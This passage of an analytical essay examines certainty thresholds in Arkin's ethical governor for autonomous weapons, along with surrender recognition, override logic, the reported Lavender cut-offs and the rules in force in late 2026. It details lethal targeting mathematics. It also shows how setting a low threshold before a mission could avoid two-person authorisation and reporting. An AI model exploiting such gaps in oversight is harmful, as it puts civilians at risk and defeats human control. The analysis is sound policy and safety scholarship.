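The deeper objection is that moral judgement is not a calculation. For Schwarz, people can be responsible for what they do because they live among others, depend on them and know that they are all vulnerable. Schwarz cites Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause, who argue that people, unlike algorithms, imagine possible futures, can depart from a fixed sequence of steps and expect others to judge them. Schwarz also draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, for whom a moral agent has to question the rules of a job and can't escape responsibility just by following them. Using a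 technical system to make decisions can obscure who is responsible for them, which Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". An officer who explains a death by saying that the score was above τ has described a procedure without giving a reason for killing that person.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons in a longer history of systematic killing. They argue that turning the whole process into a technical one encourages people to value the targets less and weakens the moral agency of those who use the weapons. If they are right, an army that expects 20 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 may come to treat them as routine.

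Schwarz also describes a reply that defenders of autonomous weapons make about responsibility. In 2015, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller borrowed the idea of a "tolerance level" from engineering. Someone sets the limits within which a system should work, and a regulator or engineer can be responsible for what happens inside them. A user who takes the system outside those limits is responsible for the results. Riesen accepts that some unforeseen harm would still be nobody's fault, but thinks the weapons' benefits outweigh this.

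This reply is weakest when the harm was foreseen. Suppose a robot with τ at 0.95 kills a farmer whom it judged 97% likely to be a legitimate target. The system worked within its limits, and the army knew when it chose τ that such deaths would happen. Regulators also approve medicines that they know will kill a few patients, but those patients might have benefited and, unlike the farmer, could usually have refused.

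An army that refuses to write down a ratio still applies one. If it lets its forces fire when they are about 95% sure, it accepts roughly the same number of mistakes as an army that publishes a ratio of 19 to 1. Publishing the ratio lets outsiders dispute it, when they might not otherwise know it exists.

That seems right, but it doesn't answer the whole critique. Soldiers can hold fire for reasons other than doubt, as Scharre's team did with the girl who had a radio. A governor could include a separate rule against attacking children, but someone would have to think of it beforehand. The reply also assumes that the robot will be built. A robot that selects its own targets needs a cut-off, and a critic may see that as a reason not to build it.

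The critique is stronger against a threshold that software recalculates in battle than against a fixed minimum. If a program estimates L and B for each target and arrives at 87%, there may be no one who judged that 87% was enough to kill that person. A fixed minimum comes from people who had time to think about it, and others can ask them to defend it.

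## Deciding what happens when the evidence falls short

Arkin's 2007 report gave the robot three possible responses to a target. If the certainty score reaches τ, the robot may use force, provided the other rules allow it. If the score is just below τ, the robot holds fire and investigates further. If the score stays low, the robot disengages without firing.

The algorithm printed in the 2009 report has no steps for resolving uncertainty about a target. It first tests whether the target is "sufficiently discriminated", and the later steps apply only to targets that pass. If a target fails, the program reports its status and restarts the loop. The report's text mentions that the robot could use special tactics to become more certain, so the omission was probably a simplification. But a robot built exactly as the algorithm is printed would neither investigate a doubtful target nor give up on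 it. It would keep scoring the target until one of them left or the score reached τ.

### Two limits instead of one

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for decisions like this during the Second World War, to help inspectors test war supplies with fewer samples. The observer sets an upper and a lower limit, then multiplies likelihood ratios together as evidence arrives. The observer accepts the claim if the product reaches the upper limit, rejects it if the product reaches the lower one, and otherwise makes another observation.

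This example uses the sensor from the earlier examples, which flags 90% of combatants and 5% of civilians, in an area where 5% of people are combatants. The upper limit is a 95% probability and the lower limit is 2%. Each look is independent of the others.

| Looks so far | Probability that the person is a combatant | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One, not flagged | 0.6% | Disengage |
| One, flagged | 49% | Look again |
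| Two, both flagged | 94.5% | Look again |
| Two flagged, then one not flagged | 64% | Look again |
| Three, all flagged | 99.7% | Check the other rules |

Another look is worthwhile only if it could change what the robot does. Suppose that a wrongful engagement is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, and that a man is 90% likely to be a fighter. One more flag would raise that to 99.4% and permit an attack. Allowing for the chance that the flag is wrong, the look is worth about 72% of the gain from a correct attack. If the man is only 10% likely to be a fighter, one flag would raise the probability to 67%, which isn't enough to attack, so a single look is worth nothing, and two looks are worth only about 4% of the gain. The drone could probably use that time better elsewhere, which is the reason for having a lower limit.

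Wald's basic method has no deadline, but a drone can run low on fuel and a target can drive away. If time runs out while the probability that the target is a combatant is still between the two limits, the robot has to hold fire. If it instead acted on whichever limit was nearer, limits of 2% and 95% would permit an attack on someone who is 60% likely to be a combatant.

### Looking again until the answer changes

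Investigating targets that score just below τ gives a robot more chances to mistakenly attack the people it was already closest to attacking. Suppose τ is 0.95 and a farmer's score averages 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between looks. Each look has a 16% chance of producing a score above τ. A robot that attacks the first time the score passes τ has an 82% chance of attacking within ten independent looks, even though it has learned nothing new about the farmer. If it instead compared the average of the ten scores with τ, the chance would be below one in 1,000.

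Wald's method avoids this problem because it also counts the unfavourable looks. In the example above, a series of looks reaches the upper limit only if it is at least 361 times as likely to come from a combatant as from a civilian. Such a series can therefore occur with at most one civilian in 361, however long the robot watches.

That guarantee depends on each look providing new evidence. If three consecutive video frames repeated the same mistake, the robot would calculate a probability of 99.7% when the evidence supported only about 49%. The robot should have to move or switch sensors before it counts another look.

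### Provoking a reaction

Arkin's 2007 report also lists provoking a reaction as a way to gain evidence, with a warning that this could cause casualties. A robot might drive straight at a man or set off a loud bang near him, then observe what he does. Provocation is attractive because watching quietly may never settle some cases, such as that of the man guarding a farm with a rifle.

Frightened civilians also run, hide or reach for something. Suppose that 60% of fighters and 50% of civilians would run from an approaching robot. Running then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so seeing a man run would raise the probability that he is a fighter from, say, 80% to 83%. But if the engineers had assumed that only 5% of civilians would run, the system would calculate 98% and treat him as identified. Testers would struggle to correct that assumption, because volunteers in a trial know that the robot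 won't shoot them.

Gunfire is stronger evidence than running, but someone who shoots at a machine coming through the gate may only be defending a family. Soldiers sometimes fire at a suspected position to see whether anyone fires back, a practice called reconnaissance by fire. If the people there might be civilians, this is already an attack on people whom the law protects while their status is in doubt, so it can't be an acceptable way to find out whether an attack would be lawful.

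Milder methods can also cause harm. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) points out that "non-lethal" weapons sometimes kill, as when a rubber bullet hits someone's temple or gas suffocates a person with asthma. The governor checks only lethal actions, so it would not check a siren or a low pass over a house, even if these were likely to cause a panic that led to a lethal attack.

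A better approach would be to treat a provoked reaction only as a possible reason to hold fire, and never as a reason to attack unless the person starts attacking other people. For example, the robot could use a loudspeaker to ask a man to put down his rifle. Complying would be a good reason to hold fire, but failing to comply wouldn't count in favour of an attack, because he may be deaf or may not speak the language. Under this rule the robot would fail to attack some fighters, and whether an army can accept that depends on the consequences of holding fire.

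### Whether robots can afford to hold fire

Arkin argues that holding fire when a target is uncertain has few drawbacks for a robot. The robot doesn't need to protect itself, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary, so it has no reason to "shoot first". This is convincing for a cheap robot operating alone. Holding fire might even have helped in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado, since a battery with no people in or near it could have waited for the aircraft's flight path to change.

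But a commander may want to protect the robot even though the robot has no wish to live. A large military drone can cost tens of millions of dollars, and losing it could end the mission. Enemies who learn that robots always wait also have a good reason to shoot first.

The formula for τ shows how this could weaken the governor. If the loss from a wrongful engagement is 19 times the gain from a correct one, the threshold is 95%. Suppose the fighter would destroy the robot if spared, and the commander considers losing the robot as bad as letting the fighter go. The gain from attacking doubles, and the threshold falls to 90%. If nearby troops are also at risk, and the commander gives their safety ten times the weight of the original gain, the threshold falls to 61%.

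Counting the troops is reasonable, and the earlier objections to a fixed minimum are strongest where lives depend on the robot. It is much harder to justify counting the robot itself, because that puts a civilian at greater risk to save equipment. An army could rule this out by giving the machine no value in the calculation, or by setting a minimum that its value can't lower. The robot will show this restraint only if someone builds it into the settings and accepts the losses that follow.

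Arkin's wider case for these weapons partly conflicts with this restraint. He includes robots that work in teams with soldiers and lists faster attacks among the military benefits. Respondents to the project's survey, which Arkin summarised for the Army, saw saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit of robots and the risk to civilians as the main concern. A robot that scouts ahead can protect both soldiers and civilians by waiting. When it is covering soldiers under fire, waiting protects civilians but puts the soldiers in more danger. Armies also train soldiers not to hesitate once they have identified an enemy, because hesitation endangers the people beside them, and commanders may expect the same of a robot.

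A reviewer could test an army's commitment by asking how many robots it is prepared to lose by holding fire, and whether it has bought replacements. If it is prepared to lose none, operators will probably come under pressure to loosen the rules after the first few losses.

### When a lawful target stops being one

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is, or in the circumstances should be, recognised as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers people who clearly express an intention to surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues treat recognising such people as part of discrimination, so a robot that can identify soldiers but can't recognise surrender does not meet the governor's assumption that the robot can discriminate.

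The 2009 governor recomputes its assertions in every cycle, which lets it respond to a surrender but could also make it discard one it has already registered. If smoke hides a soldier's raised hands, or he lowers them because he is tired, the next cycle might treat him as an ordinary combatant. The robot should therefore keep surrender and serious injury in memory until there is new evidence of a hostile act or an escape. It should not retain the "combatant" label in the same way, because it has to keep confirming that label up to the moment of attack.

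The printed algorithm has a branch for targets that have surrendered or been wounded, in which the robot notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner. This branch applies only to targets that the robot still identifies as combatants with sufficient certainty. If a soldier drops his rifle and his "combatant" score falls below τ, the robot holds fire but never reaches the step of notifying friendly forces.

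Injury may be harder to recognise than surrender, because a wounded soldier may give no signal. From above, a badly wounded soldier, a sleeping soldier and a sniper can all look like a person lying still, but the law protects only the wounded one.

Some weapons need checks after launch as well as before. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after release, from those on a "long leash", which may travel or loiter for some time. A munition that circles for an hour gives its targets much more time to surrender than a shell that lands in seconds, so it would have to carry the check on board and be able to break off its attack.

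### Sparrow's argument about surrender

Sparrow accepts that robots may become good at telling military targets from civilian ones, at least in some kinds of warfare, but thinks surrender is a harder problem. A robot has to recognise what people are doing as well as whether they are military or civilian. Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently. For Sparrow, surrendering involves three intentions: to stop fighting, to let the enemy know this, and to make it unreasonable for the enemy to miss the signal. The robot may also have to work out whether the surrender is real, because pretending to surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, a war crime.

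The point about perception is the most out of date. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that reliable, real-time object recognition from a moving machine was beyond the best computer vision systems. Software can now track people's limbs in video, and AI models are much better at interpreting a scene. Testers would have to measure whether they can do this from a drone, through smoke, and with soldiers who are new to the system.

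A robot can usually respond to a surrender without having to infer anyone's intentions, because the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender. It can also accept a higher risk than a soldier can that the surrender is false, because a trick would endanger a machine rather than a soldier's life. Arkin's claim about restraint is convincing here, at least when no troops are nearby.

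Sparrow anticipates part of this reply. If robots always accepted the signal, fighters could raise their hands whenever a robot appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. Robots that can't take prisoners make this worse, because soldiers may come to suspect that every surrender to a machine is false. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Russian soldier surrendered to a Ukrainian drone and followed it to Ukrainian lines. This suggests a machine can sometimes help take a prisoner, though people were flying the drone and had troops close enough to receive him.

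How well a robot must perform is a separate dispute. Sparrow describes three possible standards: matching soldiers as they actually behave, matching soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. Arkin's general position supports the first. The second seems the least an army should accept, since the first would let a robot match the results of soldiers who didn't bother to check. The second standard would still be hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable figure for how often careful soldiers miss a surrender.

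Sparrow considers several ways to deal with the problem of recognising surrender. Asking an operator to approve every attack would fail where the enemy jams communications. Robots could attack only people who are firing, but enemies would stop firing when a robot came near. Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons, but militias might not have them, and a soldier who lost one would have no way to surrender. Sparrow prefers to limit robots to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easy to recognise or has no agreed signal. A surrendering tank crew, for example, typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank.

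Wood (2025) makes a similar argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. To the objection that autonomous weapons miss the subtle cues separating lawful from unlawful targets, Wood replies that distinction governs how armies use weapons. By that reasoning, if a robot is poor at recognising surrender, an army could still send it against submarines, but not against infantry in a town. This answers a call for a total ban, but anyone who argues this way concedes most of what Sparrow says about infantry.

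### How much evidence of surrender should stop an attack

The word "clearly" in Article 41 suggests that the law doesn't require an attacker to stop at every ambiguous movement. There is still a moral case for stopping on fairly weak evidence of surrender. If killing a surrendering soldier is 19 times as bad as a correct attack is good, the robot should hold fire whenever the chance of surrender is above 5%.

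Few soldiers are surrendering at any given moment, so it takes strong evidence to reach the 5% threshold for holding fire. If one soldier in 1,000 is surrendering, a sign has to be about 53 times as common among soldiers who are surrendering as among those who are not. A blurred image of raised hands might be 80 times as common, which gives a probability of surrender of about 7%, so the robot should hold fire. A pause in shooting might be only three times as common, which gives 0.3%. But if an army is collapsing and one soldier in 50 is surrendering, the same pause gives nearly 6%, which is enough to stop the attack.

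But weak evidence shouldn't protect someone permanently. If the robot has a 0.1% chance per cycle of mistaking an ordinary movement for surrender, and remembers every mistake, a fighter has about a 39% chance of gaining lasting protection within 500 cycles. It would make more sense for the robot to pause the attack and look again when the evidence is weak, and to end the attack when the evidence is strong. Fighters could exploit the pauses, but each would last only a few seconds, and anyone who fired during one would lose the protection.

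If the surrender seems real and no troops can come, the robot may have to let the soldiers go, even though they could fight again. Article 41 already requires something similar of human troops. Those who capture enemy soldiers in unusual conditions of combat, and can't evacuate them, must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

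## Deciding who may set and change the threshold

In Arkin's design, developers code the governor's rules, commanders approve missions, and operators launch the robot and can overrule it in flight. The design guards some of these controls closely but doesn't seem to do the same for the threshold τ.

### Who controls what in Arkin's design

The governor's long-term memory holds the coded laws of war. Changing them takes "two-key" permission, so two authorised people must each approve the change. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for a single mission. One person writes those rules and another translates them into a form the governor can apply, and each is responsible for their part. The thresholds are also set before each mission, and the software might recommend values based on similar past missions. If commanders set τ too low on those missions, the recommended value would also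 be too low.

A component called the responsibility advisor records who accepts responsibility for a mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a partly finished version from 2009. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has approved and accepts the obligations to use force one at a time. After each one, the advisor shows news reports of relevant cases. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

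The advisor is partly a reply to Sparrow, who argued that holding a commander responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot would be unjust. Arkin's group thinks people can solve this problem by accepting responsibility openly and in advance. But it seems fair to hold people to a signature only if they knew about, and had some control over, what went wrong. A robot might kill a farmer whom it scored at 0.96 after the operator accepted an order to attack enemy fighters, someone else set τ at 0.95, and a third person trained the classifier.

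The group requires the advisor to explain how the robot determines a target's status. Showing τ and the error rate measured at that setting would be the natural way to do this, but the group doesn't mention either figure in its description of the screens.

The group tested the advisor with one experimenter, who posed as a new user and tried to start two missions. One was the attack on soldiers in a cemetery, and the other was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew is told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for both. The group did not test whether people who use the advisor obey the rules more often, leaving that to later experiments.

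### An override that works in both directions

An operator can overrule the governor by releasing an attack that it has blocked or by stopping one that it has permitted. Releasing an attack takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who each send a coded authorisation. The operator must first read an explanation of every prohibition the attack would break and tick each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Stopping an attack takes only one person and no explanation.

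Arkin and colleagues based their case for a release on the philosopher Michael Walzer's discussion of overriding the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Only people could decide to use the release, and they would take full responsibility for that decision. But the researchers generally advise against using it and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out of the design.

The formula for combining the two decisions is

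final permission = governor's permission ⊕ override

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Off | The robot can't fire |
| Block | On | The robot can fire |
| Permit | Off | The robot can fire |
| Permit | On | The robot can't fire |

The formula gives one switch two opposite effects, which is dangerous because the governor re-examines the target in every cycle. For example, the governor might permit an attack on a convoy, and the operator might see children nearby and turn the override on, which prevents the robot from firing. A few seconds later the convoy passes a mosque, and the governor changes its decision from "permit" to "block". If the override is still on, the formula now allows the robot to fire, even though the operator turned the override on to stop the attack.

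The two-key rule would prevent this if the software checked for a second authorisation whenever the governor changed its decision. An override that expired after each cycle would also prevent it, though the operator would then have to keep pressing the button. The formula itself includes neither safeguard. A safer version would use separate controls:

final permission = (governor's permission OR two-person release) AND NOT stop

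With this version, a stop prevents an attack even if the governor then permits it. Without the release, it becomes "governor's permission AND NOT stop", so people could only make the robot more restrained than its governor.

### Whether the two-key rule protects τ

The two-key rule covers changes to the coded laws of war and the release of a blocked attack. Arkin's group doesn't describe such a rule for setting the threshold τ, so under the published design one person could apparently set it alone.

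Someone could easily avoid the override procedure by setting a low threshold before take-off. If a target scores 0.80 and τ is 0.95, two people would have to authorise the attack, and lawyers would be notified. If τ had been set at 0.75, the governor would treat the same target as identified. If the attack passed the other checks, nobody would see a warning or have to authorise an override, and the system would send no report. The group holds that a robot must refuse an unlawful order, but the design gives it no way to refuse a threshold that is too low.

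The two-key rule should therefore cover any reduction in a threshold that permits attacks. It should also cover any increase in a threshold that protects something, such as the one for mosques, because raising it makes an attack easier. One person could safely make the opposite changes alone, just as one person can stop an attack.

The two-key rule would have to cover the assumed base rate and the definition of "enemy combatant" as well as the threshold τ, because an officer could raise the base rate or widen the definition instead of lowering τ.

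### Tightening the rules after a mistake

The design also includes an "ethical adaptor", which changes the robot's behaviour after something goes wrong. Arkin and colleagues modelled it on moral emotions, mainly guilt, which it represents as a number that rises when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of some weapons, and eventually all of them, for the rest of the mission. Between missions, the adaptor can revise the robot's rules, but only to make them stricter, so it could raise τ for combatants after an error but never lower it. Operators have to learn of any change to the rules before they use the robot again.

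Allowing changes in only one direction is a sensible precaution because it prevents a run of apparent successes from making the robot more likely to fire. But the adaptor responds only to errors that people detect. If a robot kills a farmer it classed as a fighter and nobody investigates, its records show a successful attack with no civilian casualties, so the adaptor does not raise τ. The adaptor seems better suited to catching a bomb that does more damage than expected than to catching a case of mistaken identity, the error τ is meant to limit.

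It is also unclear how long a stricter setting would last. The adaptor might raise τ from 0.95 to 0.97, and a commander might then enter 0.90 for the next mission. Arkin's group doesn't appear to have said which value would prevail. The adaptor would offer little protection if the commander could enter a lower number.

### Lavender and a cut-off that moved

The best-known account of people changing such a threshold in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. Lavender nominated people as targets for officers to approve, so it was not an ethical governor. But it reportedly rated people and relied on a cut-off that worked much like τ.

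In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects. The army began to rely on its lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

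The officers also said the cut-off moved. One said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Another said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that superiors constantly demanded more names.

If the 90% figure had applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. But an accuracy figure applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured. For example, a hypothetical list of 10,000 names that is 90% accurate contains 1,000 mistakes. If lowering the cut-off adds 5,000 names, of which only 70% are correct, the list then contains 2,500 mistakes and its accuracy falls to 83%, though officers may still believe it is 90%. The sample also reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is different from whether the law allowed an attack on them.

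The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful.

Later reporting supports parts of the +972 account. The same month, The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find people who resembled known members of a group. That is hard to reconcile with a simple database, although the officer said people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Israel's digital targeting tools, including Lavender, apparently relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened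 its limits on civilian harm at the start of the war. The army acknowledged its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

None of these findings establishes Lavender's real error rate or how far the cut-off moved. The claim that thresholds were lowered still rests mainly on the accounts of unnamed officers. It is plausible, because when a list runs short, whoever controls the cut-off is under pressure to lower it and loses almost nothing by doing so. An outsider could settle the matter with a dated record of each cut-off and who approved it, but no such record is public.

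### Who bears the risk and who should choose

Whoever sets the threshold τ decides how much risk civilians bear. Suppose lowering τ leads to 200 more attacks, and 90% of the extra identifications are correct. The army then attacks 180 more fighters and 20 more civilians. If each of those fighters would otherwise have had a 1% chance of killing one of the army's soldiers, the lower threshold saves about two soldiers. An officer might sincerely think this justifies attacking the 20 civilians. But the soldiers' families can complain to the army or to a politician, while the civilians' families may never learn that a threshold existed.

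In *Cutting the Cord*, Rob Trsek, an American air force officer, suggested that political leaders or military commanders could prescribe a confidence level for each type of target (Trsek, 2014). The weapon would not fire below that level, even if this meant failing in its mission. If leaders accepted a lower level to make an attack more likely, they would remain responsible for the added risk.

Trsek defined risk as the probability of misidentifying a target multiplied by the consequences. If that product is capped, an attack that could wrongly kill more people requires more certainty. If leaders allowed 0.05 expected wrongful deaths per attack, and a mistaken attack would kill everyone targeted, the threshold would be 95% for one person, 99% for a car with five people and 99.75% for a bus with 20. A single threshold for "vehicle" would require the same certainty for the car and the bus.

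Trsek expected autonomous weapons to work best against objects such as aircraft and tanks, where identification already relies heavily on electronic data. A fighter pilot who fires at a target 20 miles away often relies on a label someone else supplied, so Trsek thought it absurd to blame the pilot if the label is wrong. The same reasoning applies to an operator who launches a robot with a threshold someone else chose. But moving responsibility upwards works only if there is a record of who accepted the risk.

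Five groups could plausibly set the threshold, and each has a different weakness.

| Who sets τ | What they know | Pressures on them | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | How the classifier works and where it fails | Deadlines, sales and a product that must not seem useless | Mainly their employer and the military customer |
| Commanders | The mission, the area and the danger to troops | Protecting their troops and getting results | Superiors and, for war crimes, courts |
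| Military lawyers | The law and past investigations | Pleasing the commanders they advise | Superiors and professional bodies |
| Ministers | The aims of the war and its political costs | Deaths among their own troops and public opinion at home | Parliaments and voters |
| Treaty bodies | The interests of many states, including those whose civilians are at risk | Objections from powerful members | The member states |

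Engineers have the best evidence about what a score of 0.95 means, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Commanders know most about the place and the mission, so they are well suited to raise the threshold when an area is crowded. They are poorly placed to lower it because they are responsible for soldiers who may be safer with a lower threshold. Commanders can be prosecuted, but a court would find it hard to convict one for choosing 0.90 when no rule required 0.95.

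Military lawyers can object to an unlawful setting, but they usually advise rather than decide. Their influence also depends on their position, as Hegseth's removal of senior military lawyers showed. Of the candidates, only a treaty body might give a direct say to the states whose civilians are at risk. But it would be too slow to set thresholds for individual missions, and states that fight often would resist giving it the power.

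Ministers seem the best people to set the minimum certainty threshold, because the decision is mainly about how to distribute the risk of death, and ministers have to defend such decisions in public. They are still a flawed choice, because their voters are rarely the people in danger. Under a workable arrangement, ministers would approve a written minimum for each class of target after engineers report the measured error rates and lawyers give an opinion. Commanders could then raise this minimum but not lower it.

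A minister may know too little about the local situation. That would be a serious problem if the minister set the exact value for every mission, but it matters less if the minister sets only a minimum that commanders can raise. Ministers might also choose a low minimum to please the army, but at least a named person would have chosen it, and a parliament could ask for the reasons.

### What the rules required in late 2026

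The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023 and which still appears to apply. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test these weapons in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most of them before formal development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

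The directive doesn't set a confidence threshold or explicitly require anyone to state one. The senior officials could ask for the threshold, since they have to be satisfied that the weapon will work as intended, but they don't have to publish it. The directive requires more testing after changes to a weapon, but it is unclear whether a new value of τ would count as such a change or as an ordinary mission setting. If it is only a setting, a commander could use a value that nobody had tested. The Pentagon can also revise the directive without asking Congress.

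Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A reviewer could hardly assess an autonomous weapon without knowing its threshold, because a robot that is lawful with τ at 0.99 might attack indiscriminately with τ at 0.60. A careful reviewer would therefore approve a minimum value or a tested range, and require a new review for any value outside those limits.

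Article 36 prescribes no method for the weapons review and does not oblige states to publish the result, so a state could comply without telling anyone outside its government what threshold it had approved. Only a minority of parties are known to have a regular review procedure.

The third possible source of rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The provisional definition in the group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The draft left open whether the final agreement would be binding, and no part of it was settled until the group had agreed on everything.

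The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister had announced that 128 states had agreed, and that campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

The treaty's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International and favours binding rules, followed the talks closely. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. By about 3.30 on the final morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions"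 had disappeared.

The states agreed to draw up "an instrument" by consensus, but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The Associated Press reported in NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that they aim to do so by 2028. Under the consensus rule, any single member can block an agreement. Løvold thinks this gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, and that states that want such rules will have to look elsewhere. A smaller group of states could still write its own treaty, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out.

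None of these three sources expressly requires a state to set a certainty threshold, justify it or disclose it. The directive and the UN group's definition concern weapons that attack without further human action, so they probably do not cover a system like Lavender, where an officer approves each target, even if the officer takes only 20 seconds. Article 36 might apply if such a system counts as a new "means or method of warfare", but states disagree about how far that phrase covers software that only supports decisions.

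A disclosure rule could fill part of this gap without requiring states to agree on a number. Each army would record the threshold for every class of target, the error rate measured at that setting, and the name of whoever approved it. Armies would probably object that an enemy could exploit the information. That is a good reason to keep the classifier's cues secret, since fighters could hide them. The threshold is much less useful to an enemy, because a fighter who knows that τ is 0.95 still doesn't know what score a disguise would get. If an army still refused to publish the threshold, a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector could see the records in private, including each time someone lowered it.
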